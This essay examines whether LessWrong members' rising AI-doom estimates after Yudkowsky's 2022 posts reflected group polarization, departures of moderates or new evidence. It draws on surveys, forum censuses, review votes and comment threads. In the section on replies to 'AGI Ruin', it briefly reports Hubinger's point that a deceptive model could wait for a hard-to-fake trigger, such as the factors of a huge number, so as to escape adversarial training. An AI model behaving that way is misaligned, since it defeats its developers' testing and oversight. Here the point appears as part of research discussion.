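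They thought this explained an experiment in Colorado better than perfect reasoning does. Residents of liberal Boulder moved left after discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with one another, while residents of conservative Colorado Springs moved right. The participants had all heard public arguments about these subjects for years, and few had anything new to add.

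The same mistake can produce a very high p(doom). Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, which means odds of 1 to 4. They read an argument that should double the odds, which is one bit of evidence in the units Yudkowsky used in "Death with Dignity". The odds become 2 to 4, so their estimate should rise to 33%. But if they hear the argument from five people and treat it as five separate pieces of evidence, they double the odds five times, to 32 to 4, and arrive at 89%.

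If the five people had each found different, equally strong evidence, 89% would be the right answer. If three of them were repeating one post and the other two had their own evidence, the reader should double the odds only three times, which gives 67%. Judging whether a group has overreacted therefore requires knowing where its members got their reasons, which the members themselves may not know.

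### When agreement should count for less

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, compares double counting to reading a stack of identical newspapers and becoming more certain of the headline with each copy. Followers who repeat whatever a guru says add no more evidence than the extra newspapers do. Nguyen also describes a believer in the Paleo diet who chooses advisers because they believe in it too. Even if the advisers reached their opinions separately, their agreement is weak evidence for the diet, because they were chosen for that belief. Agreement with Yudkowsky should likewise count for less when it comes from readers whom his own writing drew to LessWrong.

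But Nguyen thinks borrowed opinions can have some value. Most scientists who accept climate change have never analysed the data, but their agreement still counts for something because they have good reasons to trust the specialists. Similarly, a LessWrong member who checked the argument of "AGI Ruin" and found no flaw adds some support for it, even though the argument isn't theirs, and much more than a member who repeats its conclusion because Yudkowsky is clever.

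Deference can move a group's average without any new evidence. Friedkin argues in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* that groups shift because some members influence others more than they are influenced in return. Imagine nine people who put the chance of doom at 20% and one prominent writer who puts it at 95%. Their average is 27.5%. If the nine each move a third of the way towards the writer, they reach 45%, and the average rises to 50%. If the writer had said 1%, the average would have fallen. Unlike in ordinary group polarization, the direction of the shift depends on who is influential, not on which way the group already leaned.

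### When the moderates leave

A group's average view can also change without anyone in it changing their mind. Yudkowsky described how this might happen in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), about fifteen years before the argument over his own pessimism. Physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape, because these carry more energy than average. Yudkowsky thought cults might similarly become more fanatical after a failed prophecy, because the first members to leave are probably the more sceptical ones, who had been restraining the rest.

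Suppose five members put the chance of doom at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%, for an average of 40%. If the two most hopeful members leave, the average rises to about 57%, even though no one has changed their mind. The people who remain then hear fewer objections, so real polarization may follow. New arrivals can have the same effect if a frightening post mostly attracts people it frightened.

Yudkowsky's other example was a mailing list where a few members insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left and most of the others stopped posting, so the list moved to the left. He advised groups to tolerate dissenters well past the point when expelling them seems justified, because once the most extreme dissenter has gone, someone more moderate becomes the odd one out.

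His cult example is weaker than the arithmetic. A commenter quoted an article about later studies of failed prophecies, which found that most groups changed their beliefs only slightly and that none zealously sought new members. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* also gives a reason to keep some people out. A technical discussion may make no progress if it has to stay open to everyone, so losing a member does not always hurt the group.

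### Bubbles and echo chambers

Nguyen uses the term "echo chamber" more narrowly than people often do when they apply it to any like-minded group. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps only because their friends have similar interests. In an echo chamber, members may hear outsiders but have already learned to distrust them. To belong, they must also accept certain core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders.

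Someone in a bubble may change their mind as soon as they read a good objection, while someone in an echo chamber may become more certain because they expected the enemy to say exactly that. Nguyen adds that a person can reason carefully inside an echo chamber and still go further wrong, since they are relying on bad information about whom to trust.

LessWrong was not a complete bubble, because Christiano, Pope and others published their objections there. An echo chamber is harder to rule out, because Yudkowsky had been scathing about other researchers' work. But criticism of a field creates an echo chamber only if the group's members also treat agreement as a condition of belonging.

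### Four things to look for

An observer can't rerun 2022 without "AGI Ruin", but can look for patterns that the explanations predict differently.

| What to check | If discussion polarized the group | If people responded to shared evidence | If the membership changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the same individuals shift? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do outsiders shift too? | Much less, so a gap opens | Yes, if they know the evidence | No |
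| Does the spread of views narrow or split? | It narrows among like-minded people; rival camps may move apart | People move the same way, and closer together if they share what they know | It narrows if one end leaves |
| Do dissenters get heard or leave? | Others ignore them, or they fall silent | Others answer them, and good objections change minds | They leave, or new members outnumber them |

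Checking whether individuals shifted requires estimates they wrote down at the time, because their later memories are less reliable. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* discusses experiments in which people read studies on both sides of an issue and then said their opinions had become more extreme. When researchers measured opinions before and after the reading, they didn't find this change. Public statements can also change when the beliefs behind them don't, as may have happened with MIRI's leaders.

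It also matters which individuals moved. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, with an average of 1.5. After discussion the last person moves to 0 and the average becomes 2. The group looks more extreme, but the only person who changed has become more moderate.

The best comparison group is people who understand AI but don't read LessWrong. If new models alarmed them too, the models explain the pessimism better than the forum does. Comparing changes in percentage points can mislead, however, because evidence that raises a LessWrong reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to 33% would raise an outsider's from 2% to only about 4%. Outsiders may also have missed a good argument, or have heard it from LessWrong readers, in which case their opinions are not independent.

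A narrower spread of opinion is weak evidence of group polarization by itself, because Glaeser and Sunstein's perfect reasoners also end up agreeing. A split between two camps is better evidence. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 students, that put equal numbers from opposing sides into the same group. The two sides should move apart if people mainly want to compare well with their own side, and closer together if they mainly respond to arguments. They moved closer together, by a wide margin. Sunstein notes that they moved least on familiar public controversies, where most people had already heard the arguments. So two camps that still disagree after a long debate may have listened to each other, but if they move further apart after seeing the same evidence, that evidence can't easily explain the shift.

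Even a few dissenters can make a large difference. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another, after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. They made mistakes on 36.8% of these trials, compared with less than 1% without that pressure. When just one other person gave the right answer, the mistakes fell by three-quarters. A single respected optimist might therefore make it much easier for others to express doubts about the prevailing view. The number of departures doesn't show whether this happened, because people also leave when they have lost an argument fairly or are tired of the subject. It is also necessary to check whether anyone answered the objections of those who left, and whether those who stayed ever changed their minds because of them.

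## Did estimates of doom rise after 2022, and among whom?

Few written estimates from before and after the two 2022 posts are available for these tests. The surveys covered different groups and different disasters, from human extinction to a future that falls far short of its potential. They show that people who worked on AI risk were already much more worried than other AI researchers in 2021, a year before the posts. They don't show a clear rise afterwards among either those specialists or LessWrong's readers, though there is no usable figure for the readers from before 2022.

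### Researchers who worked on AI risk

In May 2021, Bensinger surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at places such as MIRI, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave median answers of 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, with means of about 30% and 40%.

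Neither question was about extinction. One respondent pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still count as drastically worse than it might have been. Another answered 20% to the question about research and 90% to the one about intentions, because they thought safety research was necessary but far from sufficient. Answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

The sample may also have leaned towards pessimists, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Existential risk from AI survey results* suspected after comparing the figures with those from earlier surveys. Bensinger warned that respondents knew he considered the risk high, and that some had been following an online argument about it. The share of MIRI staff in the sample doesn't explain the result, though, since they made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named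 an employer.

Bensinger had expected more pessimism than he found. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems above 10%. On the closest question in his survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave a figure above 10%. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that his prediction had been too confident.

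In October 2022, after both posts but before ChatGPT, 42 people filled in another survey on AI risk. On average they put the chance of catastrophe at 42% if somebody builds advanced AI, and those who considered themselves at least marginally expert averaged 52%. Most had come from Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander. Of the 37 who let their answers be published, about six (16%) came from LessWrong, so the survey is very little evidence about LessWrong. Its overall average also isn't far above the higher of Bensinger's two means.

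The survey is more useful as a warning that a change of method can halve a group's p(doom) without anybody changing their mind. The same people also estimated each step of an argument for AI catastrophe that Carlsmith had published in 2021, and multiplying their answers gave only 22%. They may have had other kinds of disaster in mind when they gave the higher, direct estimate, or people may simply give lower totals when they estimate a risk step by step. The choice of average matters as much. If one person says 5% and another says 80%, the ordinary mean is 42.5%, but the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 20%. The geometric mean of the direct estimates in this survey was also close to 22%.

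The best later figure for specialists comes from a February 2026 survey of 59 people who had attended a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their shared ideas and had given them memos about the danger of AI takeover to read beforehand. If so, the selection should have raised the estimates. Yet they are about the same as the estimates from 2021, despite five years that included both of Yudkowsky's posts, ChatGPT and most of the progress that alarmed the public. The questions differ too much for this comparison to prove that opinion did not change, but the similar estimates make a large rise among specialists unlikely.

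### LessWrong's own readers

LessWrong members have run an irregular census of the site since 2009. Its most relevant question is about the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The catastrophe can have any cause, including nuclear war or a pandemic, so the answers set an upper limit on the probability respondents gave to an AI catastrophe of this kind. None of the three recent censuses had a separate question about AI.

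The 2016 census had 3,083 replies and would have made a good baseline, but the probability columns have no labels in the copy of the data available to the organiser of the recent censuses, who had to guess which question each one belonged to. The 2017 census drew about 300 replies and the 2020 census only 61. The next one, described in *2022 Survey Results*, had 186. Despite its name, it ran in February 2023, so everyone who took it had had time to try ChatGPT.

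The question was also confusing, because its heading was "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)" but the text below asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 *without* such a catastrophe. An answer of 70% was fairly hopeful from someone who followed the text, but very gloomy from someone who read only the heading. The 2023 census used the same wording, and the organiser reversed it for 2024.

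In the 2022 census, a quarter of the 161 people who answered this question gave 30% or less, the median was 70%, and a quarter gave 88.25% or more. The corresponding figures for the 493 answers in 2023 were 30%, 65% and 80%. If these are chances of survival, subtracting them from 100 gives the chance of catastrophe:

| Census | Answers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
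| 2022 (February 2023) | 161 | 11.75% | 30% | 70% | 41% |
| 2023 | 493 | 20% | 35% | 70% | 42% |
| 2024 | 236 | 10% | 30% | 65.25% | 39% |

The 2024 row needed no conversion, because people answered the reversed question directly. It matches the converted rows so closely that most respondents probably read the earlier question correctly. Anyone who misread it would have pulled the average towards 50%, which could hide a small change but not a large one.

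Between early 2023 and the end of 2024, the typical respondent saw roughly a one in three chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and this hardly changed while OpenAI released GPT-4 and several companies caught up with it. The middle half of the answers in 2024 ranged from 10% to about 65%, and near-certain doom was a minority view even among people willing to answer a hundred-question survey. In an informal poll of LessWrong readers, mentioned in a comment on Grace (2023), the average estimate for AI specifically was about 50%. Most of those voters had little karma, and estimates among the better-known ones ranged from 0–10% for Pope to 80–90% for Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later left OpenAI.

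The organiser also checked which answers correlated with regular attendance at LessWrong meetups. Among 160 people in the 2022 census, the correlation with the catastrophe question was 0.001, or effectively zero. If talking to other members made people gloomier, regular attendees might be expected to be gloomier than the rest, and they weren't. This is only weak evidence against group polarization, since the discussion that matters most on LessWrong takes place online.

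A later round, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), stayed open until January 2026, but the organiser doesn't seem to have published the results.

### Researchers outside the community

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022.

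The median does not show the rise in very pessimistic estimates. According to Grace, who leads the project, the share of researchers who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. That minority helps explain why the mean in 2022 was 14%, almost three times the median. Nearly half of the researchers gave the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more.

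There is less reason to suspect that only worried people replied to these surveys than to the others, because AI Impacts paid most respondents, usually $50 in the last stage, and didn't mention AI risk in the invitation. But the answers still depended on how the questions were worded. In 2022 AI Impacts added a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked about the same outcome resulting from people's failure to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, even though that is only one way AI could cause it.

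One reader of Grace's article wondered how many of the alarmed researchers would have reached their conclusion without LessWrong. Another found no clear relation in the public data between someone's estimate and how long they had worked in the field, though high estimates were somewhat more common among people who had studied in North America. If a new generation who grew up reading LessWrong had brought its pessimism into machine learning, newer researchers should have given higher estimates than older ones. The survey's timing and respondents also count against an effect of the 2022 posts, because AI Impacts collected the answers that summer, within about two months of "AGI Ruin", from people who mostly didn't read the site.

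AI Impacts repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 2,800 researchers. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was again about 5% (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), although ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the previous round and Yudkowsky had made his case in *TIME*. Evidence that doubled a researcher's odds would have raised 5% to about 9.5%, so the median researcher had apparently not seen evidence they considered that strong. The survey was run again in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in March 2026.

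Professional forecasters were even less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, just after "AGI Ruin", that brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI specialist saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Participants exchanged arguments for months, and the organisers offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. This is a counterexample to the idea that long discussion of AI risk must make people more extreme, although these groups included people with differing views.

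The gap between insiders and outsiders is large. The odds at 30% are about eight times the odds at 5%, or three bits in Yudkowsky's units. But the gap was about as wide in 2021, when the medians in Bensinger's survey were 20% and 30%, so the 2022 posts can't have created it.

### What well-known people said

Scott Alexander listed individual estimates in a March 2023 essay explaining why he was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at 2%, the philosopher William MacAskill at 3%, Christiano at 10–20%, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%, Karnofsky at 50% on a related question, and Yudkowsky at above 90%. He put the average for people working on alignment at about 30%, and his own estimate at about 33%.

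The list shows how much people disagreed a year after "Death with Dignity", but not whether anyone had changed their mind. For a few people, there is earlier evidence. Yudkowsky already saw almost no hope in September 2021, so his estimate of doom could hardly have risen. A commenter gave Christiano's figure as 20% in June 2022, and Christiano published similar numbers in April 2023, with a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. In the same post he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in those ten years. A journalist could fairly report either 20% or 46% as his p(doom), so someone comparing two reports could wrongly conclude that he had become much more pessimistic.

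Pope's published figures fell during 2023, from about 5% to the 1% he gave with Belrose, although the 5% was for doom more broadly and the 1% was for extinction. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" reported that Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while considering current models low-risk. Most of the surveys cover a much longer period, so his estimate is more alarming than a similar figure for the whole century. It doesn't show a trend by itself, because most of his colleagues have never published an estimate for the same event and period.

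People who publish their estimates are also unrepresentative, because someone with an extreme estimate has more reason to announce it and others have more reason to repeat it. Public talk of doom may therefore have changed a lot in 2022 while the average estimate changed little. This likely happened with MIRI's leaders, who by Bensinger's account had mainly become more open about their views.

### The posts, the chatbots or the calendar?

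If LessWrong readers did become more pessimistic at some point between 2016 and early 2023, as many of them remember, the posts are an obvious explanation, but new AI models announced that spring could also have contributed. Google announced PaLM, then one of the most capable language models, on 4 April 2022, three days after "Death with Dignity". Two days later, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In May, between the two posts, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. A reader who became more pessimistic that spring could have been responding to Yudkowsky, to the models, or to Yudkowsky's explanation of the models. Nobody ran monthly surveys, and even those might not have separated these influences.

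The effect of ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, is just as hard to isolate. ChatGPT came out after the posts and before the February 2023 census, so the census results don't separate its effect from theirs. GPT-4 is a slightly better test because it came out in March 2023, between two censuses with the same question. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 30% to 35%, then returned to 30% in 2024. Readers may have already expected models like these and so had no reason to change their estimates when they arrived. Good and bad news may also have cancelled out, since GPT-4 was more capable than earlier models but fairly well behaved, and the longest rebuttals of Yudkowsky appeared in the same year.

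The clearest change in the censuses is in when respondents expect the "singularity", a question the organisers have long asked. In February 2023 the median answer was about 2043, a date that early having been given by no more than a quarter of respondents in 2016. Three-quarters of the 2023 answers were 2060 or earlier, while the 2016 median was later than 2060. By the end of 2024 the median had moved only a little further, to 2040. Most of the change therefore happened between 2016 and 2023, during years when hardly anyone took the census. Both GPT-3 and the posts appeared in that period.

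Shorter timelines can raise the answer to a question about 2100 even if nobody changes their view of alignment. Suppose a reader has always thought that AGI, whenever it came, would have a 40% chance of killing nearly everyone. If the reader sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, the risk by then is 0.6 × 40%, or 24%. If the reader raises the chance of AGI to 95% after seeing new models, the risk becomes 38%. A survey would record an increase of 14 percentage points that "AGI Ruin" did not cause.

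The AI Impacts question avoids this problem because respondents assume that the technology will exist. In the 2022 survey, machine-learning researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, but their median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%.

Shorter timelines can justify a higher p(doom), however. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society and policymakers have less time to adapt. The experts on the panel expected that, if AI advances rapidly, it will account for about two-thirds of this century's risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. LessWrong readers who accepted this reasoning and raised their p(doom) when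 their timelines shortened would have been responding to evidence.

The people who answered the censuses also changed. About a quarter of respondents in 2022 said they had taken an earlier census, compared with 31% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. The average could have stayed steady while long-standing members grew more hopeful and pessimistic newcomers replaced people who had left, or while long-standing members grew more pessimistic and the newcomers were hopeful.

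Following the same people from one census to the next would settle this. Respondents can enter a private key, which the organiser has said sometimes makes such comparisons possible. The public data for 2022 leave the key out, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of individuals' catastrophe estimates. Even a comparison of a small group could be worthwhile. In 2024, 140 people said they had taken the census before, and if a good share of them used the same key, the organiser could find out how many had changed their minds since early 2023. To learn what the same people thought before the posts, the organiser would need surviving keys from 2016 or 2020.

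## Did LessWrong reward disagreement or filter it out?

The surveys provide little evidence of whether dissenters got a hearing or gave up and left. The forum's old posts, comments and scores, which the site has kept, are more useful. LessWrong members generously rewarded well-known critics of Yudkowsky, but some people without a reputation said they had kept their disagreements to themselves.

### How the main posts scored

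In LessWrong's annual review, members nominate posts that are at least a year old, write reviews of them and then vote. Voters can rate a post "good" (+1), "important" (+4) or "extremely important" (+9), or vote against it. In February 2024, *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranked "AGI Ruin" first, "Death with Dignity" second and Christiano's reply third among 168 posts on all subjects.

The table shows the results for the main posts in the dispute, including karma for some of them as of about 9 August 2026. "Shut It All Down" is the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's article for *TIME*. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued in his essay that pessimists should take some comfort from how well GPT-4 understands human values.

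| Post | View | Karma, August 2026 | Place in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin" | Pessimist | – | 1st (2022) |
| "Death with Dignity" | Pessimist | – | 2nd (2022) |
| Christiano's agreements and disagreements | Critic | 946 | 3rd (2022) |
| Turner on reward | Shard theory | – | 5th (2022) |
| Turner on inner and outer alignment | Shard theory | – | 13th (2022) |
| "The shard theory of human values" | Shard theory | – | 49th (2022) |
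| Mowshowitz on "AGI Ruin" | Mostly agrees with it | 168 | 113th (2022) |
| DeepMind team's opinions | Mixed | 397 | 116th (2022) |
| "Shut It All Down" | Pessimist | 274 | 6th (2023) |
| Byrnes's reply to Belrose and Pope | More pessimistic than they are | – | 55th (2023) |
| Barnett on GPT-4 and human values | Critic | 188 | 63rd (2023) |
| Pope's objections to the podcast | Optimist | 367 | 87th (2023) |
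| Pope on evolution and the sharp left turn | Optimist | – | 127th (2023) |

Critics did very well in the 2022 review. Turner's essay on reward finished far above Soares's published answer to shard theory, which came 117th. LessWrong's curators had also promoted Christiano's post as well as Yudkowsky's.

They did worse in the 2023 review. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, the site displays the top fifty posts as the best of the year, and neither of Pope's posts came close. Turner's group came 18th with an experiment on steering a language model by adding to its internal activity. A fictional debate about what the success of language models implies for alignment came 15th.

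In ordinary karma, however, Pope's objections outscored Yudkowsky's "Shut It All Down" from the same year, by 367 to 274 on LessWrong and 166 to 50 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some of the difference may be because many readers had already seen the article, which had been out for more than a week before Yudkowsky posted it on either forum.

### What a vote can tell you

Readers could give a post a high score without agreeing with it. *Vote in the LessWrong Review* (2024) told members that their votes would signal which posts were most important. Someone who thought "AGI Ruin" was entirely wrong could still rate it extremely important, because it had set the terms of the argument for two years. Agreement votes would help show whether readers agreed, but LessWrong only has them for comments, and it didn't extend them to all new threads until nearly three weeks after "AGI Ruin" came out.

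The review also gives a lot of weight to strong feelings and to established members. Ten +9 votes add as much to a post's total as ninety +1 votes. Only 333 people voted on the posts of 2022, and the 121 with at least 1,000 karma cast 56% of the votes (2,801 of 5,007). Pope's low ranking may therefore mean that the forum's regulars were less impressed by him than its wider readership was. It may also mean that, looking back, they thought a national magazine article had mattered more than a rebuttal of a podcast.

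A post's score also reflects its author's fame. Christiano was one of the best-known people in the field before he wrote his reply, and posts by authors with a lot of karma start with higher scores. Interest in the subject raises scores as well. In a comment on *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023), a reader complained that the audience had shifted so far towards AI that good posts about anything else could no longer reach the top. The reader added that a single ranking gives people who care only about AI, or only about other subjects, a reason to vote down the rest.

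Counting comments doesn't avoid these problems. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, kept a copy of the Alignment Forum's version of "AGI Ruin" from 23 February 2026. It shows 713 comments, a curated-post mark, and a score of 147 on that smaller forum. But long threads are often quarrels. When Pope remarked in March 2023 that his careful post on evolution had attracted hardly any discussion, a member of the site's team replied that people enjoy finding faults in off-the-cuff remarks, and that a substantial share of comments comes from readers who are slightly annoyed and misunderstanding one another. Pope's evolution post had 82 points in August 2026, less than a quarter of the score of his reply to the podcast.

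The forum's treatment of critics less well known than Christiano is a fairer test, and some of them scored well. Among the posts that LessWrong lists as linking to *AGI Ruin*, "Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?", from June 2022, had 137 points, and an investigation that questioned Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example had 161. These scores are close to the 168 for Mowshowitz's sympathetic commentary and the 187 for a defence of the pessimistic case from April 2023. Other critical posts had 63 and 36. The scores can't settle whether the forum filtered out disagreement, because they leave out criticism that people decided not to post.

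### The argument under "AGI Ruin"

The comments under *AGI Ruin* contain much serious disagreement. Hubinger, then at MIRI, contested Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody else could have written the list. He matched many of its points to things others had already published, and named five problems "off the top of my head" that he thought it had missed.

One of them concerns adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make a model misbehave and train the misbehaviour away. Hubinger pointed out that a deceptive model could wait for a signal that is easier to recognise than to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Its developers couldn't fake the signal, so they would never see how the model responded to it. A defender of Yudkowsky went through Hubinger's quotations and denied that one of them made the same point as the item it was supposed to match. Yudkowsky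 replied that he had been trying to list more central difficulties, but that many people could benefit from a list of a hundred others.

Another commenter made a general case against Yudkowsky's picture of the future, arguing that people dominate other animals mainly because they share knowledge and work together. The commenter reasoned that the first AGIs will enter a world where people already do both, so their advantage over people should be much smaller than people's advantage over chimpanzees. A second person accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion, because AIs that can copy themselves and read one another's code should cooperate far better than humans do. A third replied that current training methods don't produce AIs that can share their thoughts, and that developers would probably have to build in the ability. This person added that if AIs do become powerful by cooperating,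 each may be less clever than the pessimists imagine when they become dangerous.

None of these people simply declared which side they were on. One reader did find the experience disorienting, and wrote that they hated how convincing so many different people were. The reader was advised to print out an argument with wide spacing, write a reaction after every sentence, and keep track of the author's view of the world alongside their own.

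Pope, Turner and Mowshowitz each corrected or withdrew a claim in response to objections, and Byrnes persuaded a reviewer to lower their score for Belrose and Pope's essay on scheming. These changes were small, and no leading figure switched sides, but people in a closed group would have had little reason to make them.

### "They should just shut up"

The strongest evidence that LessWrong filtered out disagreement comes from the comments under Christiano's reply. When Yudkowsky learned that a researcher had written a list of disagreements and kept it private, he suggested that people might be afraid to disagree with him until someone like Christiano did. He thought the same fear had once held back the pessimists, and that this explained why the tone of the discussion had changed so quickly after he "was first to say everybody's dead". If he was right, some of the people who voiced pessimism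 in 2022 had already been pessimistic but too cautious to say so.

A commenter told Yudkowsky that he had a blind spot about his own position. When a respected leader writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone else's work is, the commenter argued, most readers conclude that "they should just shut up because they're not you" rather than taking it as an invitation to do better. The comment won wide support. Someone else wrote that the site had become noticeably more hostile since "Death with Dignity", and that they would never post their own doubts there, because even if Yudkowsky ignored them, somebody who had learned from his example would not. Another reader said that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to meet a much higher standard than people who agreed.

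One researcher in the thread agreed that the incentives were bad, and blamed both Yudkowsky's condescension and the readers who reasoned backwards from the assumption that he must be right. The researcher's remedy was to treat Yudkowsky as a source of claims, many of them interesting, and check each one without caring what he thought of the person checking. That is good advice for someone with a secure position, but harder to follow for a newcomer who needs a job in the field.

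The researcher with the private list was such a newcomer, a graduate student in mathematics who hoped to move into alignment, and gave unusually frank reasons for not publishing. In order of importance, they were:

1. Turning the notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work.
2. People might have dismissed an unknown author as a shallow and self-important beginner.
3. Somebody more established would probably write a better rebuttal, as Christiano did.
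4. Posting any idea in public was worrying.
5. "AGI Ruin" had made the student so angry that the reply might have sounded worse than intended.

The student jokingly gave another reason. They were planning to teach a course on the kind of decision theory MIRI studied and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture, so they didn't want him to know them as the author of an angry list.

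Laziness and modesty would have kept some of these criticisms off any forum. But fear for one's reputation came second on the list, and it deters critics more than supporters, because a beginner risks much less by agreeing with the most famous person on the site than by disagreeing.

Yudkowsky and his supporters defended his tone. Under "AGI Ruin", a reader who praised his work and sympathised with his poor health told him that insulting potential allies was counterproductive. He replied that he had been more polite for years, and that people had nodded along and gone on with their lives. Since that had failed, he preferred to fail in a different way. One reader said his new tone had led them to make different decisions about their life. Under Christiano's post, another said they would go to Yudkowsky first for an honest opinion of their plans, because he so obviously wasn't trying to look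 professional. Yudkowsky gave much the same defence three and a half years later in *Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments* (2025), where he wrote that "being very polite about the house burning down wasn't working". He added that he was tired, and that he would stop talking if people wanted only a polite Yudkowsky.

This is a better reason to be blunt about the danger than to scorn other researchers. The reader who complained had made the same distinction and did not object to hearing that doom was overwhelmingly likely.

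The forum also gave beginners a place to speak. Two days after "AGI Ruin" was posted, someone opened a thread for any question about AGI safety, however basic, which had 229 points in August 2026. Commenters under Christiano's post suggested going further. One wanted a place for half-formed solutions, because people who suspect that their ideas are rubbish won't offer them anywhere else. Another described a book about preventing disasters in organisations, which recommends that leaders who say they welcome criticism also arrange regular conversations with junior people. The book suggests that leaders could hire an outsider to do this, because workers are often franker with a stranger than with their boss.

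It is difficult to say how much disagreement LessWrong lost in this way, because the only accounts of the pressure come from people who overcame it at least once, by commenting. Nobody had measured this fear before April 2022, so the claim that it grew worse relies on people's memories.

### How much of an answer did Pope deserve?

The quarrel over Yudkowsky's short reply to Pope in March 2023 was partly about manners. One reader was furious that Yudkowsky had called Pope's detailed response to his ideas "kinda long". The reader wrote that pessimists often complained that nobody engaged with their arguments, and that Pope had done so. Another reader, who had donated to MIRI and mostly agreed with Yudkowsky, called the reply "insanely disappointing" and slightly lowered their p(doom) because of it.

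Others thought he had been reasonable. They said that he had already argued at length with Christiano, Ngo and Shah, that no one with a large audience can answer every critic, and that asking for the strongest point was better than silence. One commenter said he should have made the request in a private message. Another preferred a public request because anybody could then summarise the post for him. This commenter also noted that Pope had simply answered the question and that the resulting exchange had cleared something up.

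The most persuasive comment distinguished research from public argument. The commenter said that Yudkowsky had gone on a podcast to influence a general audience, and that Pope was addressing the same audience. Pope could succeed without a reply from Yudkowsky, because he was debating the impression of Yudkowsky that listeners had formed.

Yudkowsky's silence on most of the post is therefore poor evidence about who was right, since a busy person might not reply whether or not he had a good answer. Several readers said they would still have liked to know his answer, even if they could guess that he was unconvinced.

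One critic on the optimistic side advised people to ignore Yudkowsky's arguments about doom, arguing that no evidence would ever make him more optimistic. Advice like this helps to create an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense.

Yudkowsky has offered some evidence that he can change course. In Effective Altruism Forum replies collected in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that he had sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice, first in 2001, when he decided that alignment might be a problem and told the institute's main funder. He also mentioned a personal gift of cryptocurrency, partly meant to let him change his mind without worrying about money. However, the 2001 change was towards greater concern about AI, and the critic had doubted that he could move the other way.

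### Private words and departures

Pope's March 2023 post also cited the economist Robin Hanson's point about groups with a private vocabulary. This applies to LessWrong because anyone who wants to argue there about inner alignment, corrigibility or pivotal acts has to spend weeks learning the terms. People who find the conclusions implausible have little reason to make the effort, so the group hears mainly from outsiders it can dismiss as uninformed and from insiders who were interested enough to stay.

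The private vocabulary caused a particular problem for critics, although every field has terms that outsiders don't know and shard theory added several of its own. When Yudkowsky explained himself in ordinary language on the podcast and Pope replied, Yudkowsky and some of his readers objected that Pope should have addressed the technical list instead. A listener who knew only the podcast could not have known that the list existed.

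Turner was the most prominent critic to lose patience. In March 2024 he published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, in which he accused the community of having accepted bad reasoning for years. His profile on the site now begins "I don't use LessWrong much anymore", and he directs readers to his own website. By then Belrose and Pope had started their own website, along with a chat server for people who shared their outlook.

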